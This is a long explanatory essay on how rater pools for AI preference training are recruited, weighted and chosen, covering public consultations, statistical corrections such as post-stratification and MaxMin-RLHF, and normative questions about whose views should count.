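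The company then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how OpenAI's models should behave. People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 had already learned from human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Model Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect the model's training rather than the document.

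Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which to accept. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that the company updated its guidance on political content. Participants wanted political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI adopted neither. It explained that people judged each answer separately, without considering risks such as mass political manipulation. That is a fair limit on what ratings can decide, but the company still overruled the public on two of the subjects where they disagreed most.

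OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the proposed rules matched what they had meant. Its follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), reduces the risk of misreading participants by pairing disputed prompts with written criteria for a good answer. The criteria help show why people preferred an answer, and scores derived from them predicted held-out rankings.

### Can an online survey represent the world?

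The Collective Intelligence Project runs *Global Dialogues*, a regular international survey about AI. The organization says it recruits people through Prolific for sessions of 15 to 60 minutes on Remesh, a website where participants answer questions and respond to one another's views. AI companies, governments and researchers can submit questions. In one result from 2025, 58% of participants agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their local elected representatives.

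Collective Intelligence Project's *Democracy and AI* (2025) calls the survey the world's most representative signal of what people want from AI. Hadfield, who works for the project, and Konya tested how representative it is. They compared each group's share of the sample with its share of the world's population:

score = 1 − ½ × (|p₁ − q₁| + |p₂ − q₂| + …)

As before, p and q are a group's shares of the sample and the population, and the vertical bars mean that only the size of each gap counts. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and a score of 0.6 means that 40% of the sample would have to move to other groups to match the population.

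Over seven rounds of about 1,000 people each, the survey's representativeness score averaged 0.99 for gender, 0.83 for continent and 0.60 for country. When Hadfield and Konya combined country, gender and age, the average was only 0.34. Even an ideal sample of 1,000 could reach only about 0.79, because there are more combinations than people. After weighting, the average round was about as precise as a random sample of 189 people, and even that figure ignores groups with no participants.

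The World Values Survey, a large academic survey that uses random sampling, had an effective sample of about 5,700 per round but scored only 0.20 on the same combination because it covered fewer countries. The 21 countries in UNDP's survey contain 63% of the world's population, so it could not score above 0.63 for country even with perfect proportions. A pool described as "global" may therefore include a few people from each of many countries or many people from a few countries, and a developer should report which.

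### Language, access and privacy

Both OpenAI and Meta required participants to know some English, even though Meta collected ratings in five languages. UNDP interviewed people in 36 languages, but translating chatbot answers is harder than translating a short questionnaire. Meta hired professional translators for its survey and dropped some requests that made little sense abroad, such as one for advice on doing well on the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Some models also gave more traditional answers in Hindi than in English, so Hindi and English speakers may be choosing from answers that reflect different sets of values, even when the prompt is the same.

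All the projects that recruited raters online missed people without internet access. The effect is clearest in Global Dialogues, which reached so few people in rural areas that the effective sample fell to about 96 when Hadfield and Konya weighted the results by country and by urban or rural home. Phone interviews can reach some of these people, but someone who has never used a chatbot may find it hard to judge one. Huang and colleagues excluded such people from their experiment, but recommend spending more time teaching them about AI instead.

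Politics and religion are the hardest traits to balance. Meta, Anthropic and the DIVE researchers set no targets for either. Meta did ask raters about politics, but 49% of the Italians and 42% of the French either declined to answer or said they did not think of themselves in those terms. A developer can't fill a quota for conservatives if almost half of its raters won't place themselves on a political scale. It also needs population figures to set its quotas, and official ones may not exist. Because France and Italy have little or no census data on ethnicity, Meta used immigration status or nationality instead, which misses ethnic minorities who were born there as citizens.

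Some people will take part in a project that is openly about politics. The Collective Intelligence Project brought together about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives to define political bias in AI. It reports more than 70% agreement across the groups on what counts as bias.

### Cost, and consultation that changes nothing

Online recruitment costs less than older ways of consulting the public. The Collective Intelligence Project estimates that an in-person deliberative poll, in which people discuss an issue before giving their views, costs $1–2 million, and a global citizens' assembly more than $10 million. Its first Global Dialogues pilot reached 1,200 people in 68 countries and cost between a tenth and a hundredth as much. But participants had at most an hour, and their answers may be less considered than those people give after days of discussion.

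A low price also makes it easy to consult people and then ignore them. The Collective Intelligence Project says that Meta, the AI company Cohere and several governments used its results to question their assumptions or plan evaluations, but it does not name a rule or model that changed as a result. To keep its results from being ignored, the project looks for a "committed audience", an organisation that promises in advance to take the results into account, though the organisation still decides what that involves.

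Collective Constitutional AI is the easiest of these projects to check. Anthropic trained a model on the public's principles, and the researchers published the votes, so outsiders can trace a principle back to the people who supported it. OpenAI's study changed the rules for its commercial models, which is a bigger commitment, but its staff decided which proposals to adopt. The company also warned that the more fundamental a rule was, the less likely it was to accept a change. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is still investing in this kind of public feedback. A developer could make the public's influence clearer by announcing, before it recruits anyone, which rules are open to change and how much support would change them.

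## Can weighting or training methods correct an unbalanced pool?

Careful recruitment can still leave gaps, as Meta found when its labelling company missed many of the targets. A developer with an unbalanced pool can give some raters' choices more weight or change the training objective. These methods work well if the pool has enough people from every group and the developer has recorded the traits that affect their choices. Many preference datasets fail to meet one or both conditions.

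### Weighting raters to match a population

The simplest correction is post-stratification, which weights each group so that its share of the ratings matches its share of the population:

weight = group's share of the population / group's share of the pool

Suppose a pool has 80 younger and 20 older raters, but younger people make up only 40% of the population. If 70% of the younger raters and 30% of the older ones prefer answer A, unweighted support for A is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3, or 62%. To match the population, each younger rater gets a weight of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and each older rater gets 0.6/0.2 = 3. Weighted support for A is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 46%, so the weighted majority prefers B. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that favours neither answer, a model trained on the unweighted choices would give A about 99% of the time, and a model trained on the weighted choices would give A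 about 17% of the time.

To train on weighted data, the developer multiplies each comparison's contribution to the training error by the rater's weight. If some raters did much more work than others, the developer should calculate each group's share of the pool by counting comparisons rather than raters.

Weighting makes the result less precise. The effective sample falls from 100 to 50, by the formula for oversampling in the previous section, and the margin of error widens from about 10 points to about 14. Each older rater counts six times as much as a younger one. If two of the 20 older raters had chosen A instead of B, weighted support would be 52%, and the trained model would give A 69% of the time instead of 17%.

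### Several traits and very small groups

A developer often knows the population's make-up on each trait separately but not for every combination of traits. Raking needs only the separate figures. It corrects one trait at a time, repeating until all of them match the population. Suppose 50 of the younger raters and 15 of the older ones have degrees, while 40% of the population does. After the age correction, graduates make up 70% of the weighted pool. Reducing their share to 40% raises the younger share from 40% to 44%, so the developer has to correct age again, then education. After a few rounds both traits match, but the five older raters without degrees now make up about a third of the weighted pool, and the effective sample size is only 34.

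Multilevel regression with post-stratification relies less heavily on such small groups. It estimates each group's preference partly from similar groups, then combines the estimates according to the groups' shares of the population. A simplified version of the estimate is:

estimate = (n × group's own average + k × average predicted from similar groups) / (n + k)

Here n is the number of raters in the group, and k sets how much the estimate relies on other groups. If k is 12 and the estimate from similar groups is 50%, a group where three out of four raters prefer A gets an estimate of 56%. If 300 out of 400 prefer A, the estimate is 74%.

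This method can work even with very unbalanced samples. Researchers applied it to a survey of Xbox users before the 2012 US presidential election and got estimates close to those from ordinary polls, although 93% of the respondents were men and 65% were under 30. But an election poll asks many people the same question, and a respondent's party predicts the answer well. A preference dataset may contain thousands of different prompts, each rated by only one person. The method is therefore probably more useful for checking opinion on a few disputed questions than for weighting a whole dataset.

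### Copying under-represented raters' labels

In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) propose copying labels instead of weighting them. Suppose each post has six labels from one group and three from another, but the groups are the same size in the population. The weights are 0.75 for the first group and 1.5 for the second. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the developer adds one copy of each label from the second group. In the age example, each older rater's choice would appear six times.

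The researchers tested this on 3,000 tweets that many people had already labelled. They simulated two equally common kinds of rater, one less likely than average to call a tweet offensive and the other more likely, by 5 to 30 percentage points. They then trained RoBERTa, a small language model, on labels from a balanced pool, two unbalanced pools and a corrected pool.

The model's estimates of how many people would find a tweet offensive became less accurate with the unbalanced pools as the two kinds of rater disagreed more. With the corrected pool, the estimates stayed about as accurate as with the balanced pool. A standard measure of yes-or-no accuracy barely differed between the pools, so a developer who checked only this measure could miss the problem. The estimates matter for a reward model because training amplifies small differences in support.

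Copying did not help overall for hate speech, which made up only 17% of labels. But it showed signs of helping on the tweets that divided people most evenly, where the make-up of a pool matters most.

This was a favourable test, because the simulated groups differed only in the trait used to correct the pool. Eckman and colleagues point out that weighting reduces bias only if the chosen traits are related to people's answers, and that it is hard to know in advance which traits those are.

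### How much error does weighting remove in practice?

Weighting does less well with real people. *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?* (Mercer, Lau and Kennedy, 2018) tested several methods on more than 30,000 interviews from three online panels and compared the results with 24 figures from high-quality US government surveys. The unweighted results were off by 8.4 percentage points on average, and even the best method removed only about 30% of that error.

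Which traits were used for weighting mattered more than which method was used. Adding party, ideology, voter registration and evangelical identity to basic demographics removed a further 1.4 points of error, while more elaborate methods never beat raking by more than 0.3 points. The benefit of adding these traits varied by subject. For political engagement, weighting on demographics alone reduced the average error from 22.3 points to 19.4, and adding the extra traits reduced it to 10.6. For personal finance, adding them made the results slightly worse. Increasing the sample from 2,000 to 8,000 people made almost no difference to accuracy.

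Demographic weighting might correct more in a pool recruited without quotas, since these panels had already filled demographic quotas. But an error of six points is still serious for training. If a population is evenly split and the weighted ratings show 56% support for A, the trained model would give A about 92% of the time instead of half the time.

### Protecting the worst-served group

Even perfect weighting reproduces only the population's average preference, so the majority can still outweigh a small group every time they disagree. Group-robust training is instead designed to improve results for whichever group the model serves worst. In the example below, a score of 1 means everyone in a group is fully satisfied with an answer.

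| | Large group (80%) | Small group (20%) | Average | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.74 | 0.1 |
| Answer C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.6 |

Training for the average picks A, and training for the worst-served group picks C. The worst-group rule ignores group size, so it would still pick C if the small group were only 1% of the population. Average satisfaction would then be 0.60 instead of 0.89. Whether a small group should have that much protection is a moral question.

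### MaxMin-RLHF

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, begin with a proof that one reward model can't fully represent groups with different preferences. It learns the average of their preferences, weighted by how many ratings each group supplies. Its settings therefore differ from those that would suit a particular group by at least:

ε × (1 − s) / 4D

In this formula, s is the group's share of the ratings, ε measures how distinctive its preferences are, and D is an upper limit on the size of the numbers that represent an answer in the reward model. If there are only two groups, with 80% and 20% of the ratings, the minimum difference is four times as large for the smaller group.

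The researchers call this an impossibility result, but it is narrower than that name suggests. The proof assumes a simple, linear reward model. It also compares the trained model with each group's ideal, which no single answer could match if the groups want opposite things. MaxMin-RLHF also produces one model, so it can only change how far that model falls short for each group.

The method has four steps:

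1. Start with several reward models, and assign each rater to the one that best predicts that rater's choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on its own raters' choices, then repeat both steps until the groups stop changing.
3. Find the group whose reward model gives the language model's answers the lowest average score, and adjust the language model to raise that score.
4. Check which group is now worst served, and repeat.

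The method can be used on datasets that don't include raters' age or politics, as long as they identify which rater made each choice. The developer still has to choose the number of groups and put their scores on a common scale. Without a common scale, adding ten points to all of one group's scores would make that group look better served, even though the reward model's predictions would not change.

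In a small test, GPT-2 wrote film reviews for two simulated groups. The larger group, which supplied 80% of the preference data, preferred positive reviews, and the smaller group preferred short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced positive, short ones. These preferences are easy to reconcile because a review can be both positive and short.

A larger test used Tülu 2 7B, with GPT-4 simulating the raters. The table shows how often GPT-4 chose the trained model's answers over the original model's when judging by each group's preferences, averaged across three pairs of groups.

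| Training method | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| One reward model, ten times as many raters from the first group | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| One reward model, equal numbers of raters | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| MaxMin-RLHF | 56.6% | 57.2% |

The model trained on the unbalanced pool served the second group worse than the original model did. Balancing the pool accounts for nearly two-thirds of the difference between that result and MaxMin-RLHF's. Chakraborty and colleagues appear to have used equal numbers of raters for MaxMin-RLHF too, so the table does not show how well the method corrects an unbalanced pool. The test used only 50 prompts, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

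### Group Robust Preference Optimization

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply the same principle to DPO and similar methods. Their method gives each group a weight and updates it during training:

new weight ∝ old weight × exp(η × loss / group's share of the data)

The loss measures how badly the model predicts a choice by someone in the group, and η sets how quickly the weights change. The ∝ means the developer then rescales the weights to add up to one. A group whose choices the model keeps predicting badly gains weight, so its comparisons have more effect on the next update.

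In simulations, researchers compared a robust training method with weighting groups only by their share of the data. When the groups were the same size but one had preferences that were harder to learn, this weighting had no effect, while the robust method reduced the worst group's loss.

They also trained Google's Gemma 2B on GlobalOpinionQA answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each question, the preferred answer was a country's most popular one, and the rejected answer was another option chosen at random. The robust method improved accuracy for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. But the prompts told the model which country's view to give, so it could learn a different answer for each country. The test therefore does not show that the method finds a good compromise when everyone has to receive the same answer. The test also ignored minority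 opinion within each country.

Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that focusing on the worst group can make average results worse, and they offer a setting that balances the two aims. The method could also keep adding weight to a group that it can't serve any better, because a group's loss may be high when its members disagree with one another. However well the model learns the group's preferences, its average loss can't fall below about 0.33 if 90% of the group prefers one answer to the other, or about 0.69 if the group is evenly split.

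### Choosing a jury

Jury learning lets a developer change whose views count without collecting new data. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each person in a large dataset would rate the toxicity of a new comment. The developer decides who should fill 12 jury seats, such as six women and six men from several ethnic groups. The software picks matching raters from the dataset, predicts their ratings, and combines the results from many such juries. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision.

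On a scale from 0 to 4, an ordinary classifier's predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.90 on average. Adding raters' group traits reduced this to 0.81, and adding each rater's individual identity as well reduced it to 0.61. This fits Orlikowski and colleagues' finding that a person's other ratings are much more informative than their demographics. Among the main racial groups, the average error fell most for Black raters, from 1.12 to 0.65.

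The researchers then asked moderators of online communities to design juries. The 16 juries they analysed had 2.9 times the original data's share of non-White members and 31.5 times its share of non-binary members. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications, but this does not show that the new classifications were better.

Giving a group more jury seats does not add new people from that group. If the dataset has only a few non-binary raters, the software will use the same few people repeatedly. Gordon and colleagues also warn that when there is little data on a group, the model's predictions for that group may rely too much on other people's ratings. To use this method for chatbot training, a developer would have to predict people's choices between whole answers, which the study did not test.

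### Choosing between finished models

Developers also use people's votes to compare finished models, and an unbalanced pool can distort these comparisons too. Rankings usually give each model a single score, which can't represent a cycle, where people prefer model 1 to model 2, model 2 to model 3, and model 3 to model 1. A maximal lottery, a method from voting theory, gives each model a probability of being picked, set so that no rival would win more than half of its comparisons with models picked this way. In an evenly balanced cycle, each of the three models has a one-third chance.

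Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation Through Maximal Lotteries*, show that this method can be very sensitive to who votes. In their example with three models, English-speaking users prefer model 1 to models 2 and 3, and model 2 to model 3, while Spanish-speaking users' preferences form a cycle. Each preference is held by 80% of the group. The lottery always picks model 1 if English speakers make up 51% of the voters, but picks models 1 and 3 about half the time each if they make up 49%.

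The researchers propose a robust lottery, which gives the best guarantee across a range of possible group shares. If those shares could be anything, the robust lottery in this example would pick model 1 two-thirds of the time and model 2 the other third. It would win at least 40% of comparisons with any rival in either group. Model 1 alone would win only 20% of comparisons with model 3 among Spanish speakers.

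On real votes from LMArena, grouped by the language of the prompt, the ordinary lottery picked only Gemini 2.5 Pro. The robust lottery divided its choices among four models, which raised the win rate for the worst-served language group and slightly lowered it for the best-served ones. It does not retrain the models, so it cannot help a group that none of them serves well.

### Can a language model stand in for missing raters?

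If a group is missing from the pool, a developer could ask a language model to rate answers as a member of that group would. This is cheap, but the evidence suggests it is unreliable.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested 23 open models on 43,402 human ratings of politeness in emails, intimacy in tweets and offensiveness in Reddit comments. It compared each model's predicted ratings with those of real demographic groups, using OpinionQA's similarity measure. When given no demographic description, the models generally matched White and college-educated raters best.

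Adding a description helped 10 of the 11 base models. Among the 12 models with assistant training, it helped five, made little difference to two and hurt the other five. The worst results were on offensiveness, where asking these models to answer as a Black woman lowered their similarity to Black women's ratings by 0.087, equivalent to moving about a third of the ratings by one step on the five-point scale.

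The models often exaggerated differences between groups. On a scale from 0 to 1, Black raters' average offensiveness rating was 0.052 above the overall average, but asking the assistant models to answer as a Black person raised their ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet asking for a woman's view raised the models' ratings by 0.039. A developer that filled gaps this way could record a stereotype as the missing group's opinion.

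A more detailed description doesn't reliably solve the problem. In *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026), Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim tested every combination of the available traits on five tasks and five smaller models. Results were usually best with one to three traits and worse with all of them. The best combination improved four of the five models on toxicity, but four of the five did best on politeness with no description. Adding race to the politeness prompt reduced Llama's agreement with human raters from 0.349 to 0.252, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

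Even the successes are hard to use. The toxicity dataset recorded eight traits, which can be combined in 255 ways, so some combinations would probably appear to work by chance. To find out which combination works for a missing group, a developer would need ratings from real members of that group, which it doesn't have.

Neither study tested the leading commercial models, which may do better. But in models of up to 70 billion parameters, Occhipinti and colleagues found almost no relationship between a model's size and how much a demographic description helped.

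### What no method repairs

Weighting and group-robust training can only use ratings that exist. If a group is absent from the pool, there are no ratings from it to weight more heavily, no loss to measure for it, and no members to put on a jury.

Unrecorded traits are almost as difficult, because weighting can't correct for them. MaxMin-RLHF can group people by their choices instead, but this doesn't show how common each set of preferences is outside the pool.

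Weighting also assumes that raters are typical of their groups, and it can make the result worse if they aren't. Suppose that 30% of the older raters in the earlier age example prefer A, but 50% of all older people do. If the younger raters are typical, true support for A is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.5, or 58%. The unweighted figure of 62% is 4 points too high, while the weighted figure of 46% is 12 points too low.

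Finally, someone has to choose which groups count. In the group-robust example, answer C gave the large group an average satisfaction of 0.6. That average could come from three-quarters of the group having a satisfaction of 0.75 and the rest only 0.15. The dissatisfied quarter would make up 20% of the population, as many people as the small group the method was protecting. If they shared a religion, a developer that had divided people by age would not notice their dissatisfaction.

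## Which population should a rater pool represent?

A developer can weight ratings to match any population whose make-up it knows, but it has to choose that population first. The choice depends on what the raters are meant to do, which few developers state.

### What are raters for?

Coyne distinguishes three jobs that raters might have:

- Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time to judge themselves. If a rater disagrees with the designers, they can simply overrule the rater.
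- Under evidence, raters supply information that the designers lack. It may concern facts, such as whether a drug dose is safe, or a community's views, such as whether most people would find a joke offensive.
- Under authority, raters act as a small legislature. Their choices give the designers a reason to change the model because of whom the raters represent, even if the designers think the choices are wrong.

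A lone crowdworker has no such authority. Coyne argues that a group of raters can acquire it if the developer selects them at random or as a representative sample, and agrees to let their decisions count. Each job calls for a different kind of pool:

| | Extension | Evidence about facts | Evidence about a community's views | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who should rate | People likely to judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the community's views well | A random, representative sample |
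| Example question | "Which best fits company policy?" | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | "Do you think that most people would find this offensive?" | "Do you think the system should not be able to produce this output?" |
| How to check ratings | Compare them with the designers' own answers | See whether raters agree with one another | Neither check is suitable | Neither check is suitable |
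| How to combine ratings | A majority vote is usually enough | A majority vote is usually enough | Keep the share of raters on each side | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

An unrepresentative pool is a fault only for some purposes. Raters meant to extend the designers' judgment will naturally tend to resemble the designers, while a pool meant to report a community's views should match that community. Finding out whether an answer harms people requires raters from many backgrounds, in any proportions. González Barman, Lohse and de Regt argue in *Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* that members of marginalised groups can notice problems that others miss. Their example is the study of primates, where explanations of social hierarchies focused on males until more women entered the field.

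A developer can't consistently combine extension with authority. OpenAI's screening of raters for agreement with its researchers made sense for InstructGPT, because the researchers openly said that they were training the model on their own preferences. The same screening would undermine any claim that a pool speaks for the public, because it can tilt the pool towards the designers' views even if the pool matches the census on age, sex and region. If the developer then presented the result as the public's decision, it would be shifting responsibility for its own choice onto other people, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering".

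Vague instructions cause a similar problem. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless", but Coyne points out that a rater could judge this by the company's standard, the public's or their own. If raters choose differently, the dataset mixes ratings based on different standards.

Evidence and authority can support each other. People accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to get the facts right and partly because a court picks the jurors at random. Designers may also want to follow the public's view of what is offensive, and extending the designers' judgment then means collecting evidence about the public.

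Coyne recommends collecting separate ratings for different kinds of question. The developer can decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, since tone is a matter of taste and the developer owns the product. People with medical knowledge should judge drug doses, a sample of the community should judge offensiveness, and a representative body should decide how the model handles political controversy.

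Questions can be hard to sort this way. Coyne's example of a political controversy is whether a model should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne accepts that who won is a factual question, but gives the decision to a representative body because refusing to answer raises questions of democratic legitimacy. A representative pool could then vote for a model that won't state a well-established fact. Coyne also leaves open how to weigh the separate sets of ratings when they conflict, and suggests that designers, evidence or a representative body could settle this.

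### Six candidate populations

Even when a question is clearly one for "the community" to answer, the community could be a product's users, a country or the whole world. There are serious arguments for and against each.

The simplest choice is the developer. A company has a reputation to protect, and if its own staff set the standard, everyone knows who is responsible for the results. But a few employees would then set rules for millions of users, whose interests may differ from the company's. In a chapter of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel and Keeling warn that companies may build assistants that keep people engaged or dependent. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) argues that research on AI assistants has paid too little attention to this conflict between developers and users.

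One argument for drawing raters from a model's users is that they ask the questions and are affected by many of the answers. Gabriel and Keeling suggest that an assistant is aligned with a user if it benefits them when they ask and in the way they expect. The main objection is that users sometimes want help that hurts somebody else. A pool of users also leaves out people who don't use the product because they can't afford it or dislike it. If the developer keeps tuning the model to current users' tastes, those people may never start using it, and the next pool will leave them out again.

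A country's citizens already have ways of making decisions together, and census figures can be used to recruit a sample that matches them. Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* that when AI follows principles of justice that its society broadly endorses, nobody has to live under values imposed from outside. But he gives three reasons why this only works up to a point: a society may widely support an oppressive practice, countries with different but reasonable values can still come into conflict, and a global technology is hard to divide along national borders. A pool of citizens also excludes foreign residents, who may use the same public services.

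People affected by a model, whether or not they use it, have a claim based on fairness. In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) argue that a developer must be able to justify an AI system's behaviour to everyone it influences. They would therefore align AI with principles that come from a fair process, instead of with human intentions or a general aim such as being helpful, honest and harmless. The people affected are hard to identify because who they are depends partly on what the model does, which the ratings are supposed to decide. Some of those affected also can't rate answers. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, by Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, suggests that other people may have to represent small children and animals. Gabriel adds that future generations might count too.

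Humanity is the natural population for a model that people use worldwide. Gabriel thinks human rights are the best evidence that global agreement is possible, because African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions all offer reasons to support them. But agreement tends to weaken as principles become more specific. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that found convergence on five principles, including transparency, fairness and privacy, but substantial disagreement about what they meant. Africa, South and Central America, and Central Asia had little part in writing those documents. A global pool would also be very hard to recruit, as the international surveys described earlier show.

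Experts are the obvious choice when an answer can be right or wrong, because people who know nothing about a drug can't find a safe dose by voting. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* that moral questions are different. Dermatologists who disagree about whether a mole is cancerous can order a biopsy, but ethicists have no equivalent test to settle a disagreement. A developer that chooses between two ethicists who disagree is therefore largely choosing the answer.

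The people affected seem to have the best claim to be represented on questions of value. Users and citizens are partly substitutes for them, and are much easier to find and recruit. But a developer that uses either group as a substitute should say so and check whom that group leaves out.

### A question about end-of-life care

Suppose someone whose family lives where assisted dying is legal tells a chatbot that their mother is dying and has had enough, and asks what the family can do. Answer A explains hospice care, pain relief, assisted dying and the right to refuse treatment. Answer B explains the same options except assisted dying, which it discusses only if the user asks. The percentages below are invented, and the training settings are the same as before.

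A rater pool that represents users consists mostly of people who, like the person asking, want to know every option. If 60% of them prefer answer A, the trained model gives A about 98% of the time.

If the pool represents the people affected, it also includes patients, care workers and disabled people, many of whom never use a chatbot. Some may fear that raising assisted dying unprompted will make a sick person feel like a burden. If only 45% of this pool prefers A, the model gives it about 12% of the time. The mother isn't the user, but she belongs to this population, and the answer is mainly about her.

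In a pool of experts, doctors can check that both answers describe the drugs correctly, and lawyers can check the law. Both answers might pass, and someone would still have to judge whether to raise assisted dying. A medical ethicist could do that. Schuster and Kilov describe an early AI system, MedEthEx, that learned from an ethicist's judgements of cases such as a patient refusing treatment. The ethicist scored each possible response on four duties: respecting autonomy, avoiding harm, doing good and being just. The system could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. On assisted dying, an ethicist who cared most about autonomy might choose A, and one who cared most about avoiding harm might choose B. A panel would get around the technical limit, but the mix of views on the panel would then decide the answer.

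A developer following Coyne could have doctors and lawyers check the facts and a representative sample of the people affected decide what to raise unprompted. It could also add a third answer that mentions there are other legal options and asks whether the user wants to hear about them. Many people on both sides might accept that answer.

### Is rating a form of voting?

Coyne's idea of authority depends on ratings working somewhat like votes, and Schuster and Kilov doubt that they do. They argue that people can have reason to accept a decision they disagree with either because the decision-maker probably knows better, as a surgeon does, or because the procedure was fair, as in an election.

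Whether a history of substance abuse should affect a patient's place on an organ waiting list could be decided by a referendum or by a model trained on raters' judgments. In a referendum, people can debate a specific policy, and they know what each vote does. If raters instead judge hundreds of individual cases and a model learns from the results, nobody knows in advance what policy the model will follow. The raters can't debate that policy beforehand or tell afterwards how their choices affected it. Even if everyone in the country took part, the losing side could reasonably deny that this was a fair way to decide.

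This is a strong objection to treating ordinary preference data as a public mandate. It is weaker against the public consultations described earlier, in which people voted on written principles. But Schuster and Kilov reject constitutional AI as well, and a model still has to interpret whatever principles people choose.

Telling raters that their judgments will set policy makes rating more like voting, but also gives raters a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three raters score an answer from 0 to 10. Two give it 6, and the third thinks it deserves 3. If the third rater scores honestly, the average is 5, but a score of 0 lowers it to 4, closer to what that rater wants. If the developer used the median, or middle score, the result would be 6 either way, so the third rater would gain nothing by exaggerating.

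The rule for combining ratings can matter as much as the choice of raters. Conitzer and colleagues give this example, in which 23 people rank three options:

| Number of people | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| 4 | A, B, C |
| 4 | A, C, B |
| 9 | B, C, A |
| 4 | C, A, B |
| 2 | C, B, A |

Three well-known methods pick three different winners:

- The Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. C wins with 25 points, ahead of B with 24 and A with 20.
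- Instant runoff removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C. A then beats B by 12 to 11.
- Ranked pairs compares two options at a time. Majorities prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is a cycle. The method drops the narrowest of these majorities, A over B, and B wins.

Some standard RLHF methods implicitly use the Borda count, so their developers have chosen a voting rule, perhaps without realising it. No voting rule is ideal. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that with three or more options, only a dictatorship can meet three reasonable conditions: it produces a consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are, respects any preference that everyone shares, and ranks A against B using only people's views of those two. The usual response is to relax the last condition.

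*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys research that uses such conditions to identify where alignment methods fail. But social choice theory can't determine who should get a vote. Gabriel makes this point, citing Seth Baum, who calls the question of who gets a vote "standing". A developer could hold a vote on whom to include, but it would first have to decide who could take part in that vote.

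### Should everyone count equally?

Most voting rules satisfy a condition called anonymity: the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots. No one's vote can therefore carry extra weight. Gabriel connects the principle of one person, one vote with equality, but also asks whether a worldwide decision about AI should represent individuals or states.

Suppose a model serves three countries, with 80 million, 15 million and 5 million people. In the largest country, 40% of people prefer answer A, compared with 70% in each of the other two. If every person counts equally, overall support for A is 46%, and the trained model gives A about 17% of the time. If every country counts equally, each person in the smallest country has 16 times as much influence as a person in the largest. Overall support for A is then 60%, and the model gives A about 98% of the time.

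Equal weight per person lets the largest country dominate, while equal weight per country makes a person's influence depend on where borders happen to lie. Giving equal weight to religions or ethnic groups has the same drawback, and someone has to decide which groups to list. Extra weight is easiest to justify when a group would otherwise be too small to have any influence, and when the question affects that group far more than anyone else.

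*The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, a talk on algorithmic decisions, draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting people's claims in proportion to their strength. On this view, a hospice patient should probably count for more than a healthy 25-year-old when a developer decides how a chatbot discusses dying, but not when the developer decides how it discusses football. The principle is attractive but hard to apply, because somebody has to measure the strength of each claim, and almost everyone thinks their own is strong.

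The talk also argues for adding randomness to algorithmic decisions. Conitzer and colleagues similarly suggest that giving the same answer to a controversial question every time may be unfair. A model could instead vary its answers roughly in line with people's views, whereas ordinary preference training can turn a 60% majority into 98% of answers. But someone who asks once sees only one answer, so a single response that describes the main views may be fairer. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing which views to include with voting rules that allow several winners.

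### Can a majority decide questions of rights or harm?

Majority rule is easiest to defend when people who lose on one issue can expect to win on others. But a religious minority in a rater pool will probably be outvoted on every question about its own religion.

Gabriel describes rights as claims individuals hold against the group, which the group can't override by adding up benefits to everyone else. For example, it would be wrong to punish an innocent person to prevent a riot, even if most people would be better off. If a chatbot's users enjoy jokes that degrade a small group, a larger or more representative rater pool would only measure that enjoyment more precisely.

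He also gives three reasons not to take people's preferences at face value. People sometimes want things that harm them. They have preferences about how others should live, including about their sexuality, and some of these are malicious. People who have had few opportunities may learn to expect little, so a group that is used to poor treatment might give a condescending answer an acceptable score. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) goes further and rejects preferences as the target. It proposes aligning an AI system with standards that suit its role, which the people concerned would have to agree on. Representation would still matter, but mainly among the people who set the standards rather than those who compare answers.

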